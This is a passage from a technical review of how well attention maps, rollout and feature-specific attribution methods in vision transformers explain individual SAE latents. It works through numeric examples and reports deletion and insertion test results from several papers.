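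"Attention is not Explanation" found weak support for the ideas that attention agrees with gradients and that different attention weights would give different predictions. On film reviews, the average rank correlation between attention and gradients was only 0.37. The paper then shuffled the attention weights, or searched for weights as different as possible from the originals, while keeping the rest of the model fixed, and the predictions often barely changed. For one negative review, the original attention was concentrated on "waste", but an alternative set of weights put it on "was" and produced the same prediction.

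Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the correlation results but not the argument from alternative weights. The component that produces attention weights is trained together with the rest of the model, but Jain and Wallace had replaced its output by hand, separately for each text. Finding a second set of weights that gives the same prediction also doesn't prove that the first set is meaningless.

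Wiegreffe and Pinter therefore trained whole models to copy the original predictions while attending to different words. This worked, but the differences in attention were less extreme than Jain and Wallace's. They then gave each model's attention weights to a simpler network that processes each word without its context. On film reviews, this network scored 0.905 with the original weights, 0.863 with equal weights and 0.700 with weights from a model trained to attend differently. The original weights evidently contained real information about which words matter. Wiegreffe and Pinter concluded that whether attention counts as an explanation depends on whether one wants a plausible explanation or a faithful one, and warned against treating it as the single faithful account. Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, similarly found that attention "noisily predicts" importance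 but isn't a reliable indicator of it.

*The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) points out that most of this debate was about simple BiLSTM classifiers with one attention step. A ViT-B/16 has 144 attention heads, so the numerical results don't transfer to its CLS token, but several of the arguments do.

The argument about alternative weights applies directly, because a latent's activation is one number that depends on 196 or more attention weights. In the brick wall example, the CLS token could move all its attention from the wall to another patch with no beak content, and the beak latent would stay at 0.32. Wiegreffe and Pinter's reply also applies. The model did attend to the wall, even though other attention patterns would give the same activation.

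Jain and Wallace's explanation for the weak correlations also applies to vision transformers. They suspected that the BiLSTM had mixed the words together before the attention step, so that a weight on one word was a weight on many. With a simpler network that processes each word separately, the correlation on film reviews rose from 0.37 to about 0.65. A vision transformer's late patch tokens are mixed in much the same way, though those in the first layer are not.

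But both sides studied classifiers with a single output to explain, whereas here many features are read from one vector. The brick and beak latents would still have the same map even if Wiegreffe and Pinter were right about everything and the attention weights faithfully recorded how the CLS token gathers information.

Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020) came closer to the problem with the CLS token in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*. They pointed out that a token with a large attention weight adds little if its converted value vector is short, and proposed measuring the length of the weighted vector, $\lVert a_i\,W_{OV}\,\mathbf{z}_i\rVert$. In BERT, a 12-layer language model, many heads attend strongly to a separator token that marks the end of a passage. They found that this token tended to have a shorter vector when it received more attention (rank correlation −0.69), so the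 two largely cancel out and the token adds little. For ordinary words the correlation was only −0.06.

Darcet and colleagues' maps of OpenCLIP's value vectors suggest that the same may happen with attention sinks in images. This is easy to check in a particular model by measuring the vectors' lengths.

Cunningham and Muça Cirone go one step further and also take the vectors' directions into account. Their contribution weight is the share of the attention output that a token supplies, measured along the output's own direction $\mathbf{o}$:

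$$a_i\,\frac{\lVert\mathbf{v}_i\rVert}{\lVert\mathbf{o}\rVert}\cos(\mathbf{o},\mathbf{v}_i), \qquad \mathbf{v}_i = W_{OV}\,\mathbf{z}_i$$

The token rankings were tested in four language models by setting the value vectors of high-ranked or low-ranked tokens to zero and measuring how much the predictions worsened. Raw attention was the worst guide to which tokens mattered. Including the lengths of the value vectors improved the ranking, and including their directions improved it most.

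These measures are more faithful than raw attention, but they describe a token's effect on the whole output, so they still give every feature the same map. The brick wall example makes this easy to see if the two latents have perpendicular directions of length one and the value vectors contain nothing else:

| Measure | Wall | Beak | Sky | Changes with the feature? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weight | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.20 | No |
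| Length of the weighted vector | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.03 | No |
| Contribution weight | 0.81 | 0.15 | 0.03 | No |
| Contribution to "brick" | 0.70 | 0 | 0.02 | Yes |
| Contribution to "beak" | 0 | 0.30 | 0.02 | Yes |

When the length is included, the beak is correctly brighter than the sky. But the wall is still the brightest patch in the first three rows, even though it contributes nothing to the beak latent.

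### When the attention map does help

An attention weight of zero rules out a direct contribution in that head and layer for any feature, because zero times any projection is zero. Softmax weights are never exactly zero, but a very small weight still limits how much a patch can contribute. If a head gives the beak patch a weight of 0.0005 and no token's projection on the beak latent is larger than 3.0, the patch can add at most 0.0015 through that head. If the map averages 12 heads, an average weight of 0.0005 means no single head gives the patch more than 0.006.

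The researcher needs the actual weights for this, not the colours of a heat map, and the conclusion covers only the direct route.

A single head's map can also be informative if the researcher first shows that the head writes the feature. The researcher can check this by adding up the contributions from all tokens in each head and comparing the totals with the latent's activation over many photographs. If one head supplies 4.1 of an activation of 5.0, its attention map is a much better guide than an average over heads that contribute little to the latent. The map ranks the patches correctly if the projections are similar for all the patches that receive attention. They are not similar in the brick wall example, so even the map of the head that writes the beak latent would be wrong.

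Some causal evidence suggests that particular heads in CLIP write particular kinds of information. Gandelsman and colleagues used their caption labels to find heads that respond to locations, then replaced those heads' contributions with averages and tested CLIP on Waterbirds. In a ViT-L/14, accuracy in the worst group rose from 47.7% to 72.9%. Doing the same to ten random heads raised it to 57.7% in the best of five attempts. In the larger ViT-H/14, replacing the location heads' contributions raised worst-group accuracy only from 37.2% to 43.3%.

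Other heads had no clear role, and a head with a clear role may still write many features. *Interpreting ResNet-based CLIP via Neuron-Attention Decomposition* (2025) notes that CLIP has few attention heads compared with the number of concepts it learns, so each head has to encode several. The last four layers of the ViT-L/14 have 64 heads in total, while an SAE can have thousands of latents. If the same head writes both "brick" and "beak", its attention map is the same for both. To find out which features a head writes, a researcher needs to compute the projections, and can then multiply them by the attention weights and plot the contributions instead of the attention map.

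## How can a map be tested against the model's behaviour?

A map that changes with the feature can still highlight the wrong patches. To check this, a researcher has to change the image or the model and see whether the feature responds as the map predicts.

Researchers developed the usual tests to use on classifiers, so most published results measure class probability. The same tests work with the activation of a single feature.

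### The tests on a four-patch image

Suppose a photograph has only four patches, which show a kingfisher's beak, the rest of the bird, the river and the sky. The CLS attention weights, rescaled to sum to one, are 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 in that order. Two latents each have an activation of 5.0. The beak latent gets 4.0 from the beak and 1.0 from the rest of the bird, while the river latent gets all 5.0 from the river. This example assumes for now that these contributions are additive.

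In a deletion test, the researcher removes the patches one by one, starting with the brightest on the map, and records the activation each time. The score is the area under the resulting curve:

$$D = \int_0^1 \frac{z(x_{-f})}{z(x)}\,df$$

Here $z(x)$ is the activation on the full image $x$, and $x_{-f}$ is the image without the fraction $f$ of patches that rank highest on the map. A low area is good because it means the activation fell as soon as the top patches were removed. For the beak latent, the heights of the curve are 1, 0.2, 0, 0 and 0. Averaging each pair of neighbouring heights gives 0.6, 0.1, 0 and 0, and their mean is 0.175.

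An insertion test starts from an empty image and restores the patches in the same order, so a larger area under the curve is better. The heights are now 0, 0.8, 1, 1 and 1, which gives an area of 0.825. Petsiuk, Das and Saenko popularised both curves in 2018.

The other two common tests need labelled objects. The pointing game measures the share of images in which the map's brightest point lies on the object. The other test measures the map's overlap with an object mask, using the Jaccard score that Caron and colleagues used for DINO. In the example, the 60% rule keeps the two bird patches, so the overlap is perfect.

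Both latents share this map, but only deletion and insertion distinguish them:

| Test | Beak latent | River latent |
|---|---|---|
| Pointing game (object: the bird) | Hit | Hit |
| Overlap with the bird | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Deletion area (lower is better) | 0.175 | 0.625 |
| Insertion area (higher is better) | 0.825 | 0.375 |

When patch contributions are additive, removing patches in random order gives an average area of 0.5 under both curves. The map is therefore much better than chance for the beak latent but worse than chance for the river latent.

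The pointing game and the overlap score measure plausibility, because they compare the map with a person's outline of the bird. They test faithfulness only if the researcher already knows that the feature depends on the outlined region. A researcher can establish this by pasting a written word into photographs and keeping those where a text latent rises from 0 to 5.0. In those photographs the word causes the activation, so a map that doesn't highlight the word is wrong.

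The pointing game reduces the map to one point, so a single attention sink in the sky can make a good map count as a miss. Its chance level depends on the object's size, because a random point lands on an object that fills 30% of the image 30% of the time. Deletion and insertion need no outlines, but they are only valid if the activation changes because content is missing, not because the altered image is unlike the model's training images.

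Some studies also delete patches in the opposite order, from least to most important. Kurek, Trejter and colleagues (2025), in *[Re] Improving Interpretation Faithfulness for Vision Transformers*, call deleting the most important patches first positive perturbation, and the reverse negative perturbation. If the map is good, accuracy should fall quickly under positive perturbation and hold up under negative perturbation. Ayyar, Benois-Pineau and Zemmari (2025), in *There is More to Attention*, subtract the area under one curve from the area under the other to get a single score.

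Deleting in reverse order, from the bottom of the ranking, produces the same images as an insertion test but in the opposite order, as long as both tests fill the gaps in the same way. The combined score is then the insertion area minus the deletion area, which is 0.65 for the beak latent and −0.25 for the river latent.

### Measuring the feature instead of the class

A class probability can barely change even when a feature's activation falls sharply. Suppose the model recognises the kingfisher mainly by its plumage. Removing the beak might lower the probability of "kingfisher" only from 0.98 to 0.97 while the beak latent falls from 5.0 to 0.8. A deletion test that measures only the class probability would correctly show that the beak matters little to the classification, but would miss its effect on the latent.

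To test the feature, the researcher runs each altered image through the model and reads the latent's activation from the new CLS vector, keeping the SAE or probe fixed. Han and colleagues tested SAE latents this way, using insertion.

The latent has to be active on the original image, or there is no activation to remove. With an SAE that keeps only the largest activations, a latent can also drop to zero because other latents have larger activations. Recording the latent's activation before this cut-off avoids the problem.

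If a latent's activation is 5 on the full image and 1.5 when all the patches are blank, its deletion curve ends at 0.3 instead of 0, and no map can bring the area under the curve close to zero. The curve can also rise above 1 if a deleted patch was suppressing the latent.

Finally, the researcher should remove patches at the input, before the first layer, to test whether the latent depends on what is in that part of the picture. Removing tokens at a late layer can't show this, because a sky token may by then hold information about the bird. Removing that token could lower the beak latent sharply, even though removing the sky from the photograph might leave the latent at 5.0.

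### Swapping the feature

Adebayo, Gilmer, Muelly and colleagues (2018) introduced a different kind of test in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. They replaced a trained model's weights with random ones and, in a separate test, trained models on shuffled labels. If a map looks the same after either change, it can't be showing what the model learned. Some of the methods they tested were insensitive to the model's parameters or to the labels, as Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026) summarise in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*.

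CLS attention maps can pass a test that compares the trained model with one that has random weights. In the DINO study, a ViT-S/16's attention maps overlapped with objects roughly twice as much after training without labels as they did with random weights, but only slightly more after training with labels.

For a learned feature, the more relevant version of the test keeps the model unchanged and replaces the feature's direction $\mathbf{w}$ with a random direction of the same length. Raw attention and rollout always fail this test because neither uses $\mathbf{w}$.

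A contribution map can change with the latent. In the earlier brick wall example, the patches rank as wall, sky and beak by their contributions to the brick latent, and as beak, sky and wall by their contributions to the beak latent. The rank correlation between the two maps is −1.

Contribution maps for many random directions provide a useful comparison. If the maps for 100 of them are all strong at the same patch of sky, that patch probably has an unusually long value vector, and a bright spot there is weak evidence about the beak latent. Real latents that are active on the same photograph provide a stricter comparison, since a random direction may not correspond to anything the model represents.

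A map of one feature must pass the swap test, but a program that drew a different random pattern for every latent would pass too. The test shows only that the map changes with the choice of feature, so the researcher still needs deletion or insertion to find out whether it changes correctly.

### How raw attention and rollout have scored

Attention maps contain information about which regions matter for a class. *A Saccade-inspired Approach to Image Classification using Vision Transformer Attention Maps* tests DINO's last-layer CLS attention with a form of insertion. The method builds a map by taking the highest weight across the heads for each patch. At each of ten steps, it reveals a block of 3 by 3 patches around the map's maximum, then suppresses that area of the map. DINO then classifies the photograph from the revealed patches alone.

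Accuracy rose much faster with attention-guided blocks than with randomly placed ones, even though the attention-guided blocks overlapped more and so revealed less of the image. DINO recovered most of its full-image accuracy from less than half of the pixels. Maps from the first layer did worse than random placement, but results improved sharply after the third layer.

The experiment also compared attention with two models that predict where people look. DINO's maps gave about 5% higher accuracy than either. In a separate test, a ResNet-50 classified a single crop covering 2.1% of the image. It did better with crops chosen by DINO's attention than with crops from the centre, so the maps do not just highlight the middle of the image.

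But the ResNet result also shows a limit of such experiments. If a region helps a different network, it contains useful information about the class, though DINO may not have relied on it.

The same limit applies to *Token-Oriented Semantic Communication with Pretrained Vision Transformers*, in which DeiT-Tiny chooses which image patches to send to a much larger model. Citing earlier work by some of the same researchers, the paper reports that choosing patches by rollout gave lower accuracy than choosing them by last-layer attention, except when only a small fraction of the patches was sent. In the paper's examples, however, rollout covered the animal better, and last-layer attention often highlighted the background.

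The paper's shortened rollout gave the best results over the patch counts that mattered most for the application. It also beat both standard maps when DeiT-Small or DeiT-Base chose the patches. These results are a good guide to which patches to send to a second model, but to check a map for a latent in DeiT-Tiny, the researcher would have to test DeiT-Tiny itself.

*Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* tests each map on the model that produced it. The model was a small ViT trained to sort wafer maps into nine classes of defect pattern. Wafer maps are 64×64 images that show which chips on a silicon wafer are defective. The test removed pixels by setting them to zero and measured the probability of the predicted class. Rollout did clearly better than last-layer attention, with a deletion area of 0.211 against 0.367 over three training runs (lower is better).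 A random order scored 0.480 in the one run where it was measured.

The audit also tested Swin and two convolutional networks with Grad-CAM, which weights a layer's activations by the gradient of the class score. The areas for these models were between 0.432 and 0.525, close to what a random order gives in them. Grad-CAM did no better on the ViT, at 0.492, so rollout's advantage didn't come simply from using a ViT.

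Rollout still ranked far worse than RISE, a method that blanks random parts of the image and averages the masks, weighting each one by the resulting class probability. RISE scored about 0.09 on the same ViT. It has an advantage in the deletion test because it builds its map from the same kind of blanking, but it needs 4,000 runs of the model per image, compared with one for rollout.

On other images, the lead over last-layer attention was smaller or absent. The audit also tested a pretrained DeiT-Tiny on photographs from MVTec AD, a collection of industrial products with and without defects. Poolpol and colleagues tested a classifier for breast MRI scans, built on DINOv3, on 116 scans:

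| Images | Score | Last-layer attention | Rollout | Random order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wafer maps | Deletion (lower is better) | 0.367 | 0.211 | 0.480 |
| MVTec AD | Deletion (lower is better) | 0.857 | 0.770 | Not reported |
| Breast MRI | Deletion (lower is better) | 0.407 | 0.413 | 0.512 |
| Breast MRI | Insertion (higher is better) | 0.562 | 0.565 | 0.505 |

On the MRI scans, both maps beat a random order for deletion, but the differences between the two maps are far smaller than their confidence intervals. For insertion, the maps' confidence intervals overlap even with those of the random order. The classifier was right on only 57% of the scans, so a stronger model might give a different result.

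Overlap scores don't establish which map is better either. Kurek and colleagues compared maps from a ViT-Base with object outlines after an adversarial attack, which makes tiny changes to the image to mislead the model. Rollout scored 0.52 and last-layer attention 0.43. Gandelsman and colleagues found the opposite order for CLIP on unattacked images. Kurek and colleagues were reproducing an earlier study and often got lower scores than it reported, including 0.42 instead of 0.58 for Grad-CAM, so small differences between papers don't mean much.

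Modified versions of rollout can do slightly better than the standard one. Ayyar and colleagues compute a separate rollout for each head, keep only the values well above that head's average and then combine the heads. On photographs of Mexican buildings, this raised the insertion area from 0.848 to 0.867 and lowered the deletion area from 0.345 to 0.323. Scores varied far more than this between images, with standard deviations of about 0.09 for insertion and 0.17 for deletion. On SALICON, a set of scenes with several objects, the modified and standard versions differed by 0.001 on both measures.

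Ayyar and colleagues also compared the maps with records of where people looked. They argue that such measures should take precedence because people read the maps. That makes sense for a display meant to help a user. But when the goal is to locate a feature, a map would score well for showing what a person expects, even if the latent depends on the river.

### Why the tests disagree

Removing a patch usually means replacing it with something else, and the choice of replacement changes the result. When the wafer audit used a blur instead of zeros, rollout's deletion area, where lower is better, rose from 0.221 to 0.693. The ViT fell from the best of the four architectures to the second worst, and a convolutional network with Grad-CAM ranked first at 0.559.

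The audit's explanation is that a blur leaves part of a small cluster of defects visible, so removing exactly the right pixels has less effect. A blurred beak might similarly remain visible as a dark streak. The audit gives no random-order score for blurred images, so the 0.693 is hard to interpret. It also didn't test last-layer attention with a blur, so it is unclear whether rollout would still outperform it.

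In the MRI study, Poolpol and colleagues compared four ways of removing patches, using only methods that make a separate map for each class. Here are the deletion areas for a random order and for the two best methods, Grad-CAM and a version of rollout that uses gradients:

| Removed patches become | Random order | Grad-CAM | Gradient rollout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black, beyond the normal range | 0.355 | 0.347 | 0.346 |
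| White, beyond the normal range | 0.409 | 0.332 | 0.342 |
| The darkest value in the scan | 0.476 | 0.323 | 0.327 |
| Nothing (attention masking) | 0.512 | 0.336 | 0.336 |

The two methods swap places in the first row and tie in the last, but these differences are small compared with the uncertainty. The random column matters more. With extreme black patches, even a random order quickly destroys the model's confidence, so a good map can beat it by only about 0.01. With attention masking, the same maps beat it by 0.176.

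Attention masking stops the other tokens from attending to a patch, so the researcher can remove its influence without choosing a colour to fill it. Poolpol and colleagues consider this the most principled option. It still changes the computation, because the remaining attention weights grow so that they sum to one, and masking one attention sink can create another. A model trained only on complete images may also respond oddly to half an image.

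**Patches interact.** The four-patch example assumed that contributions add up. The deletion and insertion areas then always sum to 1, so they contain the same information. Real features often depend on combinations of patches. For example, if the photograph also showed the beak's reflection in the water, either the beak or its reflection might be enough to activate the latent fully. The "Despair" latent that Han and colleagues described instead needs both the pills and the frowning face.

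Now take a map of a four-patch image that ranks one of the two important patches first and the other last:

| What the latent needs | Deletion area | Insertion area |
|---|---|---|
| Either patch | 0.875 | 0.875 |
| Both patches | 0.125 | 0.125 |

With the reflection, the map scores very well on insertion but very badly on deletion, because the activation stays at 5.0 until the last patch is removed. With "Despair", the results are reversed. In both cases the map highlighted one important patch and missed the other.

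Removing patches can also help a model classify an image. In the experiment that revealed images in ten steps, DINO classified more photographs correctly in at least one step than it did when shown the full images. Some of this is probably because it had ten chances to be right. But other objects in a photograph can also push the model towards a wrong answer, and a map without negative values can't show that.

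**Insertion and deletion scores can rank methods differently.** On the photographs of Mexican buildings, Ayyar and colleagues compared seven methods, and a gradient-based attribution method called AttnLRP had by far the lowest insertion area, at 0.552. Its deletion area of 0.315 was better than that of ordinary rollout. Reporting only the deletion curve would therefore have put AttnLRP ahead of rollout, while reporting only the insertion curve would have put it well behind.

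Overlap and deletion results can conflict just as strongly. Among the four pairs of model and standard method on MVTec AD, rollout on the ViT had the best overlap with the outlined defects (0.244) and the worst deletion area (0.770). The audit interprets this to mean that the attention covers the defect but doesn't rank the pixels the model uses.

There are other possible reasons. Each pair used a different model, and some models may stay confident longer than others regardless of the map. Zeroed pixels on a product may also look like a new defect, which would keep the probability of "defective" high. The overlap scores are limited because the masks always keep the brightest half of the image. A defect that covers 5% of the image can score at most 0.10, even if the map finds all of it.

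**Some methods use information about the class to make a map.** In the MRI study, Grad-CAM had a deletion area of 0.336 when it made maps for a particular class. When Poolpol and colleagues averaged its maps over all the classes, the area rose to 0.475, worse than last-layer attention or ordinary rollout. They conclude that part of the advantage of class-specific methods comes from information about the class rather than from better tracing of the computation.

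The same caution applies when a researcher compares an attention map with a map made for a beak latent. If the attention map does worse, it is the worse guide to this latent, but it could still be a good summary of how the CLS token gathers information.

### Testing a map of one feature

The most informative combination of tests for a single feature is a feature swap followed by deletion and insertion, measured by the feature's activation. The swap alone rules out raw attention and rollout as maps of one particular feature. The deletion and insertion curves can still show how well an attention map happens to match the feature, and whether a map made for that feature ranks the patches correctly.

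Both curves are necessary because patches can interact. If the curves disagree, the researcher can remove the highest-ranked patches in pairs. If removing the beak or the reflection alone doesn't change a latent's activation, but removing both reduces it to zero, then either one is enough to keep the latent active.

Attention masking is a good default for removing patches, with a blur or another realistic fill as a second method. If masking the beak lowers the latent's activation to 0.8 but blurring it leaves the activation at 4.5, the blurred shape may still be enough to activate the latent. A stronger blur, or a patch of river copied over the beak, would help check this.

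The scores also need baselines. A random order is the minimum, and an order that starts from the centre is harder to beat. In ImageNet tests by Ayyar and colleagues, a fixed central blob had a combined score of 1.26, compared with 0.02 for a random map and 8.05 for their filtered rollout.

A third baseline, specific to features, is how much the same removal lowers the other latents active on the image. For example, removing the map's top 20 patches might lower the beak latent by 84%. If the other active latents fall by 80% on average, those patches matter for nearly everything in the CLS vector, whereas an average fall of 15% would mean they matter especially for the beak latent.

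These tests need more than one image. In the wafer test, rollout's deletion area averaged 0.211, with a standard deviation of 0.233 between images, so a single image could easily have made the map look perfect or useless.

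## How can a map be made for one particular feature?

A map of one feature has to use the feature's direction in its calculation, which raw attention and rollout never do. Researchers can read the feature from every patch token, weight the attention by its effect on the feature, multiply late tokens by their effect on the feature, or trace the activation back to the input image. Each of these methods can produce different maps for the beak latent and the river latent. But a bright patch means something different in each kind of map, and brightness alone never proves that the patch caused the activation.

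### Reading the feature from every patch

The cheapest map comes from applying one encoder row to each patch token in turn. Lim, Choi and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Selective Remapping of Visual Concepts During Adaptation*, built an SAE for this purpose, called PatchSAE. They trained it on the CLS token and all 196 patch tokens that leave layer 11 of CLIP's ViT-B/16, with 49,152 latents. For latent $k$, patch $i$ gets the value

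$$m_i = \text{ReLU}(\mathbf{w}_k\cdot(\mathbf{h}_i - \mathbf{b}_d))$$

where $\mathbf{h}_i$ is the patch token's vector, $\mathbf{w}_k$ is the encoder row and $\mathbf{b}_d$ is the SAE's offset. To display a latent, they multiply each patch of the photograph by its value, which blacks out the parts where the latent is inactive.

In two photographs of hens that differ in style and background, one latent fires on the hen in both, while latents for "yellow" and "net" fire in only one. Another latent detects the word "MILK". Once the model has processed a photograph, computing one latent's map takes 196 dot products, or about 150,000 multiplications. Maps for other latents can reuse the same pass through the model.

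CLIP also uses the information in these latents. When Lim and colleagues replaced the layer's output with the SAE's reconstruction, ImageNet accuracy fell only from 68.25% to 64.82%. With every latent switched off, accuracy was 0.1%. Switching off the latents that fire most often for a class lowered accuracy far more than switching off the same number of random ones. But they made these changes to all the tokens at once, so the results don't show which patches mattered, or whether a latent acted through the patches or the CLS token.

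To map a CLS feature this way, we also have to assume that a latent means the same thing on a patch token as on the CLS token. This may not hold even when one SAE covers both. PatchSAE averages its training loss over all tokens, so the CLS token gets 1/197 of the weight, or about 0.5%. Han and colleagues also found early-layer latents that appear only at the CLS position, and the maps for these would be completely dark. Some directions do carry over, though. Vilas and colleagues found that the class directions a supervised ViT-B/16 applies to its CLS token also picked out the right class from two thirds of the last layer's patch tokens.

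A researcher can check this for a single latent by recording its CLS activation and its highest patch activation on each of, say, 1,000 photographs. If the photographs with the highest CLS activations show birds and those with the highest patch activations show blue fabric, the map locates blue things and gives no information about the CLS feature. PatchSAE's score for a whole image counts the patches on which a latent fires, so it can't replace the CLS activation. A river latent that fires on 90 patches would score higher than a beak latent that fires on two, even if the beak latent were much stronger in the CLS vector.

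A latent can also fire far from its cause even when its meaning on patch tokens is clear. In *Into the Rabbit Hull*, Fel, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained an SAE with 32,000 latents on a base-size DINOv2 model with registers. They found that classification relies on latents they call "Elsewhere" concepts, which fire everywhere in the image except on the object. These latents still depend on the object, because they stop firing when it is removed. Fel and colleagues interpret them as a learned form of negation.

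Suppose DINOv2 has such a latent for kingfishers, and the bird covers 30 of a photograph's 196 patches. The activation map would highlight the other 166, so a researcher would probably label the latent "river and sky". Painting over part of the river would leave the latent active on the rest of the background, while painting over the bird would turn it off everywhere. The map would accurately show where the latent fires, but it would not highlight the bird that the latent depends on.

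### Weighting attention by its effect on the feature

Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2020), in *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization*, kept rollout's multiplication of matrices across layers but changed what goes into each matrix. Where rollout uses the identity plus the average attention, they use

$$\bar{A}^{(\ell)} = I + \mathbb{E}_h\!\left[\left(\nabla A^{(\ell)} \odot R^{(\ell)}\right)^{+}\right]$$

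The gradient $\nabla A^{(\ell)}$ measures how much a chosen class's score would rise if each attention weight in layer $\ell$ rose slightly. The relevance $R^{(\ell)}$ is the share of the score that the method assigns to each weight as it works backwards from the output. The symbol $\odot$ multiplies the two entry by entry, the plus sign replaces negative results with zero, and $\mathbb{E}_h$ averages over the heads. To map a learned feature, a researcher can replace the class score with the feature's activation, since the formula doesn't require a class.

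Chefer and colleagues tested the class version in a ViT-Base on ImageNet. They removed between 10% and 90% of the pixels in the order given by each map and measured the area under the accuracy curve. They also compared the maps with object outlines in 4,276 photographs:

| Map | Most important pixels removed first (lower is better) | Least important pixels removed first (higher is better) | Mean intersection over union |
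|---|---|---|---|
| Raw attention | 23.99 | 45.55 | 46.37 |
| Rollout | 20.05 | 53.10 | 55.42 |
| Gradient-weighted relevance | 17.03 | 54.16 | 61.95 |

The new map does best on all three measures, though its lead over rollout is small when the least important pixels are removed first. A variant that used only the last layer came close, scoring 18.01, 52.43 and 59.93. Most of the gain over raw attention therefore came from weighting the last layer's attention rather than from multiplying across layers. These results are for class maps, and a method that can separate a dog from a cat may still fail to separate a beak latent from an eye latent.

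The same group later published a simpler method, TransMM, which uses the attention weights in place of $R^{(\ell)}$. TransMM needs only the attention maps and one backward pass for their gradients, whereas the original method needs special rules for every type of layer (Šula, 2026, *Faithful Attention Attribution in Vision Transformers for Chest X-Ray Interpretation*).

With one layer and one head, TransMM reproduces the contributions in the brick wall example. The gradient for each patch is the projection of its value vector on the feature, so the beak latent's map shows 0 for the wall, 0.30 for the beak and 0.02 for the sky. With more heads or layers, TransMM's values can differ from the contributions. If a patch adds 0.30 to the latent through one head and subtracts 0.30 through another, it contributes nothing overall, but TransMM gives it 0.15 because it discards the negative value before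 averaging across the two heads.

The scale of the feature can change the map as well. If $B_1$ and $B_2$ are the gradient-weighted attention matrices of two layers and a researcher multiplies the feature by $c$, the product becomes

$$(I + cB_2)(I + cB_1) = I + c(B_1 + B_2) + c^2 B_2B_1$$

The last term covers routes that use attention in both layers. Doubling the feature's scale quadruples this term but only doubles the direct routes. The scale of an SAE latent is largely a convention, because doubling its encoder row and offset and halving its decoder column leaves the reconstruction unchanged. Two equivalent versions of the beak latent could therefore get different maps.

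### Adding an SAE to the gradients

Šula also proposed feature-gradient attribution, which uses SAEs to correct a TransMM map. For each patch $t$, the method takes the activations $f_{t,k}$ of the SAE latents and the gradient $\mathbf{g}_t$ of the class score with respect to the patch token. It then computes

$$s_t = \sum_k f_{t,k}\,(\mathbf{d}_k\cdot\mathbf{g}_t)$$

where $\mathbf{d}_k$ is the direction that latent $k$ adds to the reconstruction. A patch scores high if it contains active latents that raise the class score. The method converts these scores into multipliers for the attention that each patch receives. A patch with the median score keeps its weight, and the others gain or lose by up to a fixed factor, such as 10.

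Šula tested this on chest X-rays, on endoscopy images and on 10,000 ImageNet photographs. One of the measures, SaCo, ranges from −1 to 1 and checks whether groups of patches with higher scores on the map affect the prediction more when they are blanked. The other, faithfulness correlation, picks random sets of 20 patches and correlates their total score on the map with the drop in the class score when they are blanked. As a control, Šula also shuffled the decoder so that each latent had another latent's direction:

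| Images | Measure | TransMM | With the SAE | With a shuffled decoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | SaCo | 0.459 | 0.507 | 0.434 |
| Chest X-rays | Correlation | 0.309 | 0.442 | 0.319 |
| Endoscopy | SaCo | 0.504 | 0.656 | 0.567 |
| Endoscopy | Correlation | 0.479 | 0.525 | 0.480 |
| ImageNet | SaCo | 0.250 | 0.337 | 0.242 |
| ImageNet | Correlation | 0.314 | 0.358 | 0.250 |

The SAE improved both measures on all three collections, by 10% to 43%. In a deletion test the gains were smaller, from 2% to 11%, and the gain on endoscopy images could be due to chance.

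Šula concludes from the shuffled decoder that the improvement depends on the meaning of the latents. The formula suggests a simpler explanation. Leaving out the SAE's offset, the sum over latents is

$$\sum_k f_{t,k}\,(\mathbf{d}_k\cdot\mathbf{g}_t) = \mathbf{g}_t\cdot\sum_k f_{t,k}\,\mathbf{d}_k = \mathbf{g}_t\cdot\hat{\mathbf{h}}_t$$

This is the gradient times the SAE's reconstruction of the token, so the individual latents no longer appear in it. The SAEs explained about 89% to 99% of the variance in the tokens, so multiplying the gradient by the original token would probably give similar scores without any SAE. Shuffling the decoder breaks the equality. That control shows that the decoder has to match the encoder, but it can't show that splitting the token into latents helped. The other two controls, which used only the activations or only the gradients, don't show that it helped either.

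To make a map for one latent, a researcher can keep only that latent's term, $f_{t,k}\,(\mathbf{d}_k\cdot\mathbf{g}_t)$. The map shows where the latent raises or lowers the class score, but what caused the beak latent to activate could be somewhere else. Šula used such terms to learn why some maps had become worse. A fur latent correctly strengthened the map on border collies but weakened it on a giant panda's fur. A latent for feathers and animal skin lowered the patches' scores in 96% of cases, including on the bodies of vultures and bald eagles.

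Feature-gradient attribution also needs an SAE for every layer it corrects, and the best settings used three layers at once. Šula trained the SAEs for the medical images on patch tokens only, so none of their latents were learned from the CLS token.

### Multiplying late tokens by their gradients

Brocki and colleagues use a gradient times a token directly in their class-discriminative attention maps (CDAM). They designed the method for classes but also give a version for concepts that the model has no label for. A researcher collects $n$ images that share something, such as stripes, and averages their final CLS vectors $\mathbf{l}(X)$ into a concept vector:

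$$\mathbf{l}_c = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{X} \mathbf{l}(X)$$

For a new image, the dot product $\mathbf{l}\cdot\mathbf{l}_c$ measures how much its CLS vector resembles the concept. The map then gives patch $i$ the score

$$S_i = \sum_j T_{ij}\,\frac{\partial\,(\mathbf{l}\cdot\mathbf{l}_c)}{\partial T_{ij}}$$

where $T_{ij}$ is entry $j$ of token $i$ as it enters the last attention layer, after normalisation. Using a feature's direction $\mathbf{w}$ instead of $\mathbf{l}_c$ gives a map for a probe direction or an SAE latent that reads the final CLS vector.

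If the attention weights stay fixed and the CLS vector changes only through that attention layer, $S_i$ equals the per-patch contribution $c_i(\mathbf{w})$ from the brick wall example. The full gradient also accounts for the last MLP and for how changing a token changes the attention it receives. Unlike TransMM, CDAM keeps negative values, so it can show that a patch of sky lowers the latent.

Brocki and colleagues tried concept vectors on a DINO ViT-S/8. With ten images of stripes, the map highlighted a zebra's body but not a cheetah's, and with ten images of animal tails, it tended to highlight the cheetah's tail. A concept vector made from 30 photographs of hammers also highlighted the wooden handles of screwdrivers. The map may be correct and the concept badly named, because the average contains whatever the example images have in common. Thirty photographs of kingfishers above rivers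 would give a vector that partly represents rivers.

They tested the class version on 1,000 ImageNet photographs that contain several objects. For each map, they blurred pixels from most to least important and then in the reverse order, and took the area between the two curves of the class score. They also repeated the test with a map made for the wrong object and measured how much the area fell:

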